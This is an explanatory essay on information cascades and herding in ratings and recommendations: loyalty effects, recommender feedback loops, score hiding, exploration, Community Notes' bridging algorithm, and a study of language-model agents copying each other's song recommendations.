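Loyalty could also affect people who are only trying to get the right answer. Berger, Feldhaus and Ockenfels (2018) tested this in *A shared identity promotes herding in an information cascade game*. They divided 144 participants into two groups by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and members of each group chatted briefly about another painting. Participants then played the usual urn game in groups of six. Each drew a ball that pointed to the right urn two times in three, and they earned money only for being right.

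In some games everyone belonged to the same group, and in others each person chose after someone from the other group. Participants were about 7 percentage points more likely to make the same guess as the person before them if the two shared a preference in paintings. They were about 50 points more likely to do so if the colour of their own ball supported that guess. A taste for Klee is irrelevant to guessing the urn, and sharing a group did not make participants significantly better at following the previous person when that person was right.

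In *Sequential decision-making with group identity*, Van Parys and Ash (2018) found that players conformed more when more of the people before them belonged to their own group. Information from members of their own group made players more likely to herd on the wrong choice, and their average earnings fell. Van Parys and Ash suggest alternating between groups when people decide in turn. They report a similar pattern in preliminary hearings at the US Supreme Court, where justices were more likely to conform to colleagues from their own party when that party made up more of those who had already spoken. However, justices from the same party may agree because they share a view of the law.

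Neither game shows that players were signalling loyalty, since they gained nothing by doing so. They may have trusted people like themselves more than others. Either way, their choices revealed less about their private signals.

### Party lines that could have gone the other way

If people adopt their own group's opinions and reject the other group's, chance could decide which group holds which opinion. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, with 2,271 participants divided among ten worlds. In eight worlds, participants saw only which party was more in favour of a statement, and in the other two they did not see this. The statements covered unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies.

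Seeing which party was ahead made people side with their own party. They gave the same answer as most earlier participants from their party 62 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the independent worlds. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties grew from 10 to 29 percentage points.

Which party favoured a statement more was close to random, and differed in 49 percent of comparisons between two of the eight worlds. In one world most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while in four others the reverse was true. The partisan gap among the first ten people to respond had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. Independent answers were a much weaker guide to the final gaps, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

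Unlike the Music Lab worlds, the worlds in Macy and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of correcting themselves. The researchers had designed the experiment to make correction difficult. Participants saw which party was more supportive but not the size of the gap, so a few people who broke ranks did not weaken the signal until the other party took the lead. The researchers argue this is realistic because people usually know which party backs a policy but not by how much.

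The effect was weaker in a second experiment, with 2,310 participants. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for the parties' positions and predict which party would agree more, with a $100 prize for the best predictions. The correlation with the first ten people's answers fell to 0.42, and the correlation with independent answers rose to 0.69. Thinking about why a party might hold a view apparently turned participants' attention back to the view itself.

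These results apply best to new issues. The researchers chose statements on which few people had firm opinions, and they accept that religious and moral commitments shape views on subjects such as abortion. It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to loyalty. Each question began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", which invited a partisan answer. But participants never met, and some may have treated their party's position as advice on a subject they knew little about.

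### Preference falsification and silence

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they actually convey to others. In the loyalty model, preference falsification is the gap between t and the report. A person who has sincerely come to love the *Great Fugue* because of their friends is not falsifying their preference.

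Silence can mislead as much as a false statement. Suppose 30 of the music club's 100 members would honestly give the piece a 9 and the other 70 would give it a 3. If the 70 keep quiet, the average published rating is 9, although the average opinion is 4.8. Each of the 70 sees only praise and may conclude that nobody else is bored, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. Psychologists call this shared misjudgement of others' opinions pluralistic ignorance.

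This kind of agreement can collapse suddenly. Suppose one of the 70 would speak up if one other person already had, another if two had, another if three had, and so on. At first, nobody speaks. If a visitor then calls the piece dull, the first of them admits to agreeing, which is enough for the second, and soon all 70 have spoken without learning anything new about the music except what the others think of it.

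From the outside this looks like a fragile information cascade, but a secret ballot would distinguish the two. People in a cascade mostly believe the crowd is right, so they would vote with it, whereas the club's members would vote against the piece by 70 to 30. Publishing that result would be enough to free the members to speak, but people in a cascade need new evidence about the option itself.

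### Are partisan answers sincere?

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in political surveys. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the economy is growing. Some may be supporting their side by giving answers they do not believe, which is called expressive responding. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) describes an attempt to replicate a 2018 study that suggested people sometimes knowingly choose a wrong answer for this reason.

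Graham and Yair (2023) asked people to be honest when answering questions about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. If Republicans had only been pretending to believe that the election was stolen, the request should have reduced the number who said so. None of the five estimated effects on Republicans was larger than two percentage points or statistically significant, and three were in the opposite direction. This suggests that most Republicans who said the election was stolen believed it, although a polite request may not be enough to make someone stop pretending.

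Paying for correct answers has reduced partisan differences more reliably. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans about future inflation before and after the 2024 election. When respondents received a flat fee, the gap between the parties was large, and it reversed when control of the White House changed. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap by about 70 percent.

But money can also make people think harder. The payments reduced disagreement within each party as well as between the parties. In the loyalty model, members who stop following the party line should differ more from each other. The narrower spread therefore suggests that participants also made better forecasts, unless some members of each party had been exaggerating much more than others. Payment is harder to use for a question such as election fraud, where someone who distrusts the official answer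 may still give it to collect the money.

Reviews of the research are cautious. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that partisan differences in survey answers are often not "sincere, considered differences of belief", but that it is difficult to determine what causes them. Many respondents may be guessing, for example, rather than lying or stating a firm belief. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) finds the evidence for insincerity limited and ambiguous. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026), Matthew Graham's review of two decades of research found that survey design can meaningfully change how polarised people appear, but that expressive responding alone does not seem to explain most partisan gaps. Graham also studied how the parties swapped views of the economy after the 2024 election, and attributed the change mainly to real shifts in judgement, according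 to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

On balance, the evidence suggests that most partisan answers are not deliberate pretence, though loyalty exaggerates some of them. But sincere answers are not necessarily independent, since a voter who believes whatever the party says adds no more evidence than one who pretends to.

The survey results do not settle whether people are sincere when they join organised review campaigns, in which a group urges its members to praise or attack a product. Survey respondents answer a question in private, while campaigners volunteer a rating in public and may never have tried the product. Someone who gives a film one star because of its director's politics may be expressing a sincere opinion of the director. If 200 viewers give the film an average of 7 out of 10 and 300 campaigners give it a 1, its average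 falls to 3.4. To find out what the campaigners think of the film itself, a site would need to know which of them had watched it and whether they would give the same rating anonymously.

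## How scores and rankings amplify or correct copied errors

A website that sorts posts by votes influences later votes. Suppose posts A and B are equally good, and A happens to get the first upvote, which puts it at the top. Of every 100 visitors, 70 read the top post and 30 read the one below it, and a tenth of readers upvote what they read. Every 100 visitors then give A seven votes and B three. After 1,000 visitors, A leads by 71 to 30. If the site trains a recommender system on these votes, the system will estimate that A is more than twice as appealing as B. It will show A to more people, and their votes will go into the next round of training.

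The same loop can keep a worse post on top. Suppose 15 percent of B's readers upvote it, compared with 10 percent of A's. B gets 4.5 votes from every 100 visitors and A still gets 7, so A's lead keeps growing. B would catch up only if its readers were more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to upvote as A's.

All the readers in this example judge for themselves, but copying makes the loop stronger. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes how users who conform to the majority make the data more lopsided, which gives later users a larger majority to conform to.

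Dividing votes by views would solve the problem here, since it gives 10 percent for A and 15 percent for B. But the ratio is unreliable for a post with three readers and undefined for a post with none.

In the comments on Johnicholas's forum post, Roko listed the scores of eight recent posts on the site (0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 14, 19 and 23) and suspected something like a cascade. Nebu suggested that many readers start with the highest-rated posts and stop when they run out of time. Good posts then keep collecting votes, while bad ones sink to about zero and stay there because hardly anyone sees them. Eight posts are too few to prove this, but it would explain why none had a score of −23, a score that a cascade of downvotes should sometimes produce.

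### Simulations of the loop

Researchers once disagreed about whether recommender systems help people discover obscure products or make popular products more popular. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar showed that both can happen at once. Suppose ten people each read a different author, and a recommender leads them all to split their reading equally between that author and the same new one. Each person now reads two authors instead of one, but the new author accounts for half of all the reading, whereas each author previously accounted for a tenth.

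Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a system that repeatedly learns from choices it has influenced. Their 100 artificial users chose items based partly on their own preferences and partly on how high the system ranked each item. When the researchers trained the system once, similar users' choices briefly became more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. When they retrained it every round, users' choices became more alike than under ideal recommendations, but users did not get more of what they liked. The users whose choices converged most generally benefited least.

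Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. All three recommendation methods suggested more popular films as the rounds went on. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28 percent of the users, drifted further from their starting point than men's did.

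The feedback loop in these simulations results partly from their assumptions. Mansoury and colleagues' simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so they could not skip a film because it looked bad. In Music Lab, people listened to songs before downloading them, which allowed good songs to recover. Chaney and colleagues' simulated users weighed their own preferences, so their result is better evidence that retraining can do harm even when people have some judgement.

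### Measurements on live services

Evidence from real services is scarcer. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed attempts to break such loops and found 24 recent studies that met its criteria. One criterion was that researchers had tested their method on a live service or in a simulation, which ruled out about 90 percent of the studies on popularity bias. Most of the excluded studies presumably used a fixed set of past ratings, which can't show how users would have responded to different recommendations.

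*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a live experiment on a news site. Some readers saw personalised recommendations, and a control group saw the site's usual list, which weighted popularity heavily. On average, readers with personalised lists clicked on less popular articles than the control group did. The least active readers relied most on popular articles, perhaps because the site had less data on their interests.

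The simulations, in which personalised systems increased concentration, used a different baseline from this experiment, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Chaney and colleagues compared each system with ideal recommendations, while the news site compared personalisation with a list that already favoured popular articles. Replacing a popularity list with personal recommendations can weaken the feedback loop even if the new system creates a milder one. The experiment measured short-term effects, so it can't show whether concentration would have returned after many rounds of retraining.

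### Collecting judgements before showing the score

The simplest way to stop people from copying a score is to hide it until enough of them have voted. If five people independently judge a post, and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 6 percent.

This is half the error rate of the forum whose readers saw the score and then voted for what was probably true. With 11 independent judgements, the majority is wrong about 1 percent of the time.

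The site also has to ask voters the right question. People asked "What did you think of this post?" can give a personal impression, while people asked "Is this a good post?" may give a final belief that includes what they have inferred from other people's votes. A count of impressions gives later readers new evidence, but a count of final beliefs may count the same evidence many times. One of Johnicholas's commenters, Erik, imagined a site that counted the two separately. Readers would use the impressions to form their beliefs, and the site would use the beliefs to choose its front page. Erik then noted that the second count was probably unnecessary, because software could calculate the same result from the impressions.

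Another commenter, John_Maxwell, raised a harder case, in which someone reads a post that seems slightly good but has a much higher score than better posts. They could upvote it because they liked it or downvote it because its score is too high. A downvote might improve the current ranking, but it would no longer record the reader's impression of the post, and its meaning would depend on the score at the time. Readers don't face this choice if the score is hidden.

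Hiding only a post's vote count may achieve little. In the experiment with Reddit's trending feed, a post's position affected what people chose to read, while its vote count had no significant effect. Sorting posts by hidden scores still reveals most of the same information, so posts need a random order while they collect their first votes. The author's name can also sway voters. LessWrong users had a tool called the "anti-kibitzer" that hid comments' vote counts and commenters' names.

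Independent votes also help only if someone combines them well. Dasaratha and He's participants made poor use of independent guesses even when they saw many. Websites have an advantage because software can count the votes and show readers the result.

### Do hidden scores deprive readers of useful information?

Readers use scores to decide what is worth their time. One of Johnicholas's commenters, aleiby, could not keep up with all the posts on the site and saw help in choosing what to read as the only reason to make scores public. Popularity can also help people find good things, as van de Rijt argued about the download counts in Music Lab. If a site never showed its scores, every visitor would have to choose what to read without help from earlier readers' ratings.

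A site needs to hide scores only from the first few voters. In the forum example, a reader who sees a post in an upward cascade can be 86 percent sure that it is good. If the first five readers vote without seeing the score and most of them like the post, the sixth can be 96 percent sure. The first five get no help from the score, but everyone after them gets better information than a score visible from the start would have given.

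The drawback of hiding scores is small for a post with 1,000 readers but large for one with eight, so small forums have less to gain. They could instead show each reader the score as soon as that reader has voted. Readers who want to use the score to decide what to read could see it immediately, if the site left their votes out of the first count. Another commenter, MichaelHoward, liked knowing what other readers thought and wanted hiding to be optional. This would work if enough people chose to hide scores, though they might not be typical readers.

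False votes on a news site have shown that visible scores can sway people. To measure how much a particular site would gain by hiding scores, its owners could hide them on randomly chosen posts for a while, as a commenter called anonym suggested. Apart from whether their scores were visible, the two groups of posts would then differ only by chance.

### Letting some people ignore the crowd

Hiding scores protects the first votes but doesn't help a good item that people later stop seeing. Sites can help such items by getting some people to try things regardless of popularity, which computer scientists call exploration.

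In the example at the start of this section, the site could show the two posts in a random order to 5 percent of visitors and rank the posts only by those visitors' votes. After 10,000 visitors, each post would have about 250 readers from this group. B would have about 37 upvotes and A about 25, with about a 95 percent chance that B was ahead. If the site randomized the order for 5 percent of visitors but ranked the posts by everyone's votes, A would stay on top, because most of its votes would still come from its position.

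Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that occasional independent choices can prevent permanent wrong cascades. In their model, people choose in turn as in the basic cascade model, but each has some probability of ignoring the others and following their own signal. Nobody else knows who has done so, but people can still learn from the number of dissenters, because a wrong cascade produces more of them. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, 70 percent of those who follow their own signal will depart from a wrong cascade, but only 30 percent from a correct one.

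Too few independent choosers may fail to correct a wrong cascade, because they may all come before it starts or happen to have wrong signals. But if a fixed share of people ignore the crowd forever, those people will keep making avoidable mistakes. Peres and colleagues found that it is best for person number t to ignore the crowd with probability c/t, where c depends on the accuracy of the signals. The chance that person t chooses wrongly then also shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

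For signals that are right 70 percent of the time, their formula gives a c of about 24. The first 24 people all follow their own signals, the 240th does so with probability 10 percent, and the 2,400th with probability 1 percent. Of the first 10,000 people, about 170 ignore the crowd and about 50 of those choose wrongly, while the others make comparatively few mistakes. Without these independent choosers, a wrong cascade occurs 15.5 percent of the time, so on average about 1,550 of the 10,000 choose wrongly. The formula is for the long run, and these figures are approximate.

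*Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) finds a similar trade-off when people see only some of the earlier choices. If they see too many, wrong cascades form, and if they see too few, they rely too much on their own fallible signals. Even in the best network, the expected number of wrong choices grows logarithmically with the population.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends more exploration when it is less clear what a user will enjoy. Showing varied content then reveals more about the user's tastes and gives less familiar items a fairer chance. EigenTrust's rule of reserving 10 percent of downloads for unknown members has a similar purpose. However, the proof by Peres and colleagues assumes that everyone wants the same thing. If tastes differ, a dissenter may simply like something else, and the site needs more exploration to learn about each kind of user.

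### Who bears the cost of exploration

People who explore help everyone who comes later, but they can expect a worse result themselves. Overconfident people may explore without compensation. In a model by Bernardo and Welch that Peres and colleagues discuss, "entrepreneurs" give their own signals too much weight. They prevent permanent errors only if they ignore the crowd completely, because modestly overconfident people eventually join a wrong cascade too.

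Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, concluded that a site could get rational people to explore without paying them by giving recommendations while withholding some of the evidence behind them.

Suppose restaurant A deserves either four stars or one, with equal probability, and restaurant B deserves five stars with probability ¼ and one star otherwise. A's expected value is 2.5 stars and B's is two, so Ann, the first diner, goes to A and reports her experience to a review site. If A turns out to deserve four stars and the site publishes this, nobody will try B, even though it may deserve five.

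Instead, the site tells Bob only where to go. If A was bad, it sends him to B, where he can expect to gain one star. If A was good, it sends him to B with probability x, and he can expect to lose two stars. Bob does not know which has happened, so he is willing to follow the advice as long as

½ × 1 − ½ × x × 2 ≥ 0,

which means that x can be as high as ½. If Bob did not go to B, the site can send Carol there. She will follow the advice because the site may be recommending B on the basis of Bob's good meal. By the time Dan arrives, the site knows which restaurant is better.

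When x is ½, Bob's expected value is 2.5 stars, the same as if he ignored the site and went to A, so he gets no benefit from Ann's experience. Early diners give up that benefit so that the site can explore, and later diners benefit from the exploration.

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, modeled a site that gradually learns a product's quality. The best policy in their model is to recommend the product to everyone once the site has found that it is good, and until then to recommend it to only a fraction of users, a practice they call "spamming". The fraction starts very small because users have little reason to trust a recommendation made before the site has had time to learn anything. It then grows, but drops to zero if the estimated probability that the product is good falls too low.

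Users in these models know the policy and still choose to follow it, so it does not depend on deceiving them. Real users may still feel deceived, particularly if a seller has paid for the recommendation. The policy also requires the site to withhold ratings that users might want, and it fails if they can find the same information elsewhere. For songs and short posts, a site can avoid these problems by openly labelling a few items as new and occasionally showing one to each user, since a bad song wastes only a minute. When trying an item takes more time or money, both the case for withholding information and the objection to it are stronger.

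### Surprisingly popular answers

Hidden scores and exploration produce independent evidence, but independent people can still share a misconception. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

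Suppose that a newspaper column has praised restaurant A. If A really is better, 80 percent of diners think so. If B is better, 60 percent still think A is, because of the column. The diners know these percentages and, before eating, consider the two restaurants equally likely to be better. Someone who leans toward A after eating puts the odds that A is better at 80:60 and predicts that 71.4 percent of diners will say A. Someone who leans toward B puts those odds at 20:40 and predicts that 66.7 percent will say A.

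| | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Diners who say A | 80% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Majority answer | A | A |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A | B |

The majority says A in both cases, so its answer carries no information. The surprisingly popular rule is right in both, because every diner predicts a share for A between 60 and 80 percent. When A is better, its actual share of 80 percent is above the average prediction, and when B is better, A's share of 60 percent is below it.

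Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement comes from people who know both the right answer and why others get it wrong. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, can guess that many people will say Philadelphia.

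The rule doesn't work on a site that displays the current tally, because people could copy the tally as their prediction. It also requires asking twice as many questions, and voters can manipulate it. A group that wants A to win can answer A and predict that almost nobody else will. Prelec's earlier "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) rewards people for predicting accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Honest answers earn the most on average if everyone else is honest, but an organised group can break that condition.

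### Payments that depend on a threshold

When people have money at stake, the timing of payment can affect what their choices reveal. Cong and Xiao's working paper *Up-Cascaded Wisdom of the Crowd* models crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, where supporters pay only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose that ten people decide in turn whether to support a project, each with a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Ann and Bob decline. In the basic model, their refusals start a cascade, so Carol declines even if her own signal is good. Now suppose that nobody pays unless at least six of the ten pledge support. If Carol pledges and too few people follow, she loses nothing. If only people with good signals pledge, a project that just reaches the threshold has six good signals and four bad ones, which puts the odds in its favour at (7/3)², or about 5.4:1. Carol can therefore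 safely pledge if her signal is good, and Dan can infer her signal from her pledge.

Pledges reveal information only if people with bad signals have a reason to decline. In Cong and Xiao's model, they decline at first because pledging could mislead later people into funding a bad project, which they would then have to pay for too. Once support is strong enough, they pledge despite their signals, so cascades of support can still occur. But if the project's owner can choose both the price and the funding target, the most profitable choice also makes wrong cascades disappear as the crowd grows, so that all good projects and no bad ones get funded.

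These theoretical results assume that people know how accurate others' signals are and can't change their minds after declining. In a small crowd, a good project may still miss its target by bad luck. The mechanism is also hard to apply to ordinary ratings, because a site would have to pay raters and later establish who was right. It is most useful where the main danger is a cascade of people declining because others did, which ratings cannot correct.

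### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Loyalty to a group can bias ratings even if nobody sees the score. Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), deals with this by looking for agreement across groups. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (½) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful.

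Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula that the system uses to predict how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i<sub>u</sub> is the user's generosity and i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness. The viewpoints of the user and the note are f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub>. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The system infers these viewpoints by finding the values that best fit all past ratings, so users who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up close together.

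A note's score, i<sub>n</sub>, is what remains after the formula accounts for generosity and viewpoint. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists the main requirements for publication as an i<sub>n</sub> of at least 0.40 and an f<sub>n</sub> between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose that 90 left-wing users (f<sub>u</sub> = 1) and 10 right-wing users (f<sub>u</sub> = −1) rate two notes. For simplicity, all users are equally generous (i<sub>u</sub> = 0), and μ is 0.2.

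| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users who find it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Right-wing users who find it helpful | 0% | 80% |
| All users who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint, f<sub>n</sub> | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, i<sub>n</sub> | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the partisan note, i<sub>n</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> have to satisfy 0.2 + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>n</sub> = 1 for the left and 0.2 + i<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>n</sub> = 0 for the right, which gives the values in the table. Adding another 900 left-wing users who rate the note helpful would not change those values. Until February 2022, Community Notes used a majority rule that required 84 percent of raters to find a note helpful. That rule would have published the partisan note but not the bridging one.

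The actual system also penalises large values when it fits the formula, and it penalises i<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as f<sub>n</sub>. If either viewpoint or helpfulness could explain a pattern of ratings, the system therefore attributes the pattern mostly to viewpoint.

In the earlier model of loyal reports, bridging can remove bias from opposing loyalties, but not an error that both groups share. Suppose both groups privately rate something 6, but one group's line is 9 and the other's is 3. If members report the midpoint between their own opinion and the line, the groups report 7.5 and 4.5, and weighting the groups equally recovers the 6. But if both lines are 9, both groups report 7.5, and the bias can't be detected from their ratings.

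### Did bridging improve the notes?

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the majority rule ended. Users' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among users active in both periods. Negative ratings became more common but followed group lines less closely.

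Ten independent evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. They gave the later notes a higher average score, 28.8 compared with 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also could not rule out the effects of other changes on the platform. The study is therefore better evidence that people changed how they rated notes than that the notes improved.

More recent data suggest that the published notes are fairly good. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which avoids relying on people already interested in the post. Laprevotte examined 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Among those X had published, about 91 percent of the random users' ratings were favourable, excluding ratings of "somewhat helpful".

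### Too few notes, too late

X published 91,670 of those notes, or about 11 percent. Meta, which has a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes about 6 percent. Notes on X have appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, according to Bertani and colleagues, but half of a typical post's reposts happen within about six hours.

One cause is the penalty on i<sub>n</sub>, which holds back notes that have few ratings. Let r be the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what generosity and viewpoint would predict. Laprevotte shows that with k ratings, the note's score is approximately

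i<sub>n</sub> = r × k / (k + 9)

The score reaches 0.40 after nine ratings if r is 0.8, after 18 if r is 0.6, and after 36 if r is 0.5. Requiring this many ratings helps prevent a note from being published because of a few lucky or organised ratings, but many notes never get enough. Laprevotte found about 179,000 unpublished notes that met the other main requirements and whose ratings were already good enough on average. Of those old enough to have had a full chance, 44 percent received no usable ratings after the first day. AI systems, which X has allowed to write notes since July 2025, add to the number of notes awaiting human ratings.

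Raters agree more easily on notes about some subjects than others. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27 percent of notes about scams and fraud, but about 7 percent of notes about elections and 6 percent about Israel and Gaza. X published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9 percent of notes overall. Adjusted for how few ratings the Greek notes received, the rate was 11.7 percent, so the main problem was a shortage of raters. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging cannot correct bias by omission, and readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate.

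Another limitation is that the formula uses a single scale for viewpoints. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 213 million ratings, adding a second scale clearly improved its predictions, while a third added little. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 72 percent of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but 12 percent of those that caused the most.

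Adding the second scale would not be enough to get these notes published, because their estimated helpfulness is low with either one scale or two. Some may simply be less helpful. X would also have to decide whether bridging requires agreement across both divides, which would block more notes, or across either one, which would publish more.

### How raters respond to the system

Publishing a note changes how people rate it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30 percent of the 43,782 displayed notes they studied later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes attracted many more ratings once they were visible. People whose views resembled the note writer's became more supportive, and people with opposing views became more negative. Some of the removals may have corrected mistakes, but different groups of people rated the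 notes before and after publication, and a note could lose its helpful status without any new evidence about its accuracy.

Rewards for raters can also undermine the independence the formula relies on. In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a user's ratings match the system's eventual verdict on a note and falls when they don't. New users need a minimum score before they can write notes, so they have a reason to predict the verdict instead of reporting their own judgement, the opposite of what Prelec's rewards are meant to encourage.

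*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that ratings changed as expected under this incentive. The share of users on the minority side fell from 42 to 36 percent, and those who stayed moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 users active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters becoming more open-minded, or other events on the platform, could explain some of these changes. But users who had joined before the policy shifted more than those who joined after it, which is consistent with adaptation to the new incentive. The paper proposes giving more weight to users whose ratings are consistent after allowing for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. This method predicted ratings better than the existing one.

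Organised groups can also exploit systems that look for agreement between opposing sides. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. Laprevotte also cites research showing that accounts can position themselves to imitate this agreement.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as for five notes that X has already published, counting support and opposition on each side separately. Used alongside the current system, this rule would have published 39 percent more notes, and random users rated the additions about as highly as the notes that only X's system chose. In Laprevotte's tests, the rule cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24 percent to 6 percent, but raised the share that five accounts working together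 could get published from 4 percent to 18 percent.

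## AI agents that see each other's choices

AI systems already write some of the notes that people rate on X. Increasingly, AI agents also choose and rate things themselves. These agents are programs that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out tasks. Agents that work in groups can often see each other's choices, so they could herd much as people do.

### Music Lab with language models

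*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* repeats the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models in place of people. The agents judged 48 songs that an AI system had generated for the experiment, so the models were unlikely to have learned about the songs' popularity in training. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation added one to a song's count before the next agent's turn.

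Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents that saw no counts, and 16 worlds of 720 agents each that did. Eight of these 16 were "weak influence" worlds, which listed the song titles in random order, and eight were "strong influence" worlds, which listed the most recommended songs first. There were 168,480 agents across all models.

The main measure is how far the recommendations in a world with counts diverge from those in the independent world:

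D = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is song i's share of recommendations in the world with counts, and q<sub>i</sub> is its share in the independent world. D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds. The second measure, unpredictability, is again the average difference in a song's share between two worlds.

When agents saw counts, their divergence (D) was on average about nine times the human level, or about four times when the songs were also ranked. These ratios exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because D grows faster than the change in shares. Suppose two songs would each get half of the recommendations without copying. If copying makes the split 60:40, D is 0.02. If it makes the split 80:20, the shares have moved three times as far, but D is 0.19, nearly ten times as large.

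The gap between models and people is smaller for unpredictability, which compares shares directly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were on average only modestly more unpredictable than people. The other models were more than twice as unpredictable. In the ranked worlds, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

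The ratio fell from nine to four because ranking the songs increased divergence much more among humans than among the models, most of which showed little position bias. The worlds with unranked songs are therefore a better test of how agents respond to the counts themselves.

### Less self-correction

Fifteen of the 16 human worlds corrected themselves to some extent, but in the models' worlds the change went in different directions, and in the ranked ones it averaged close to zero.

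One possible reason is that each agent could read only four songs. If most agents pick the songs with the highest counts, nobody reads the rest, and a good song at the bottom cannot recover. When agents could read 12 songs, average divergence in the ranked worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in all 13 models. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.024 to 0.020. Making the models' answers less random did not reduce herding.

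A world may show no improvement because it stayed close to the independent choices from the start and had little error to correct. The test is also less informative when a few songs take nearly all the recommendations, since the order of the other songs then depends on a handful of choices. And 720 agents may be too few to show a slow correction.

### More capable models herd less

The researchers compared each model's herding with its score on an index that combines tests of coding, science, problem-solving and work as an agent. More capable models diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 in the ranked worlds and −0.55 in the unranked ones, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

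The next table shows how well a song's share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents each predicted its popularity in the ranked worlds. The second column of correlations covers only the agents that came after the first 30.

| Model | Capability score | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation with first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
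| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the outcome, which had little to do with what agents chose independently. With the most capable models, the outcome correlated strongly with both the early agents' choices and independent choices, so the early agents were often recommending songs that later agents would have liked anyway. The human correlations are 0.56 and 0.72, but they are hard to compare with the agents' because a human world had far fewer downloads than an agent world had recommendations, which makes the human shares noisier.

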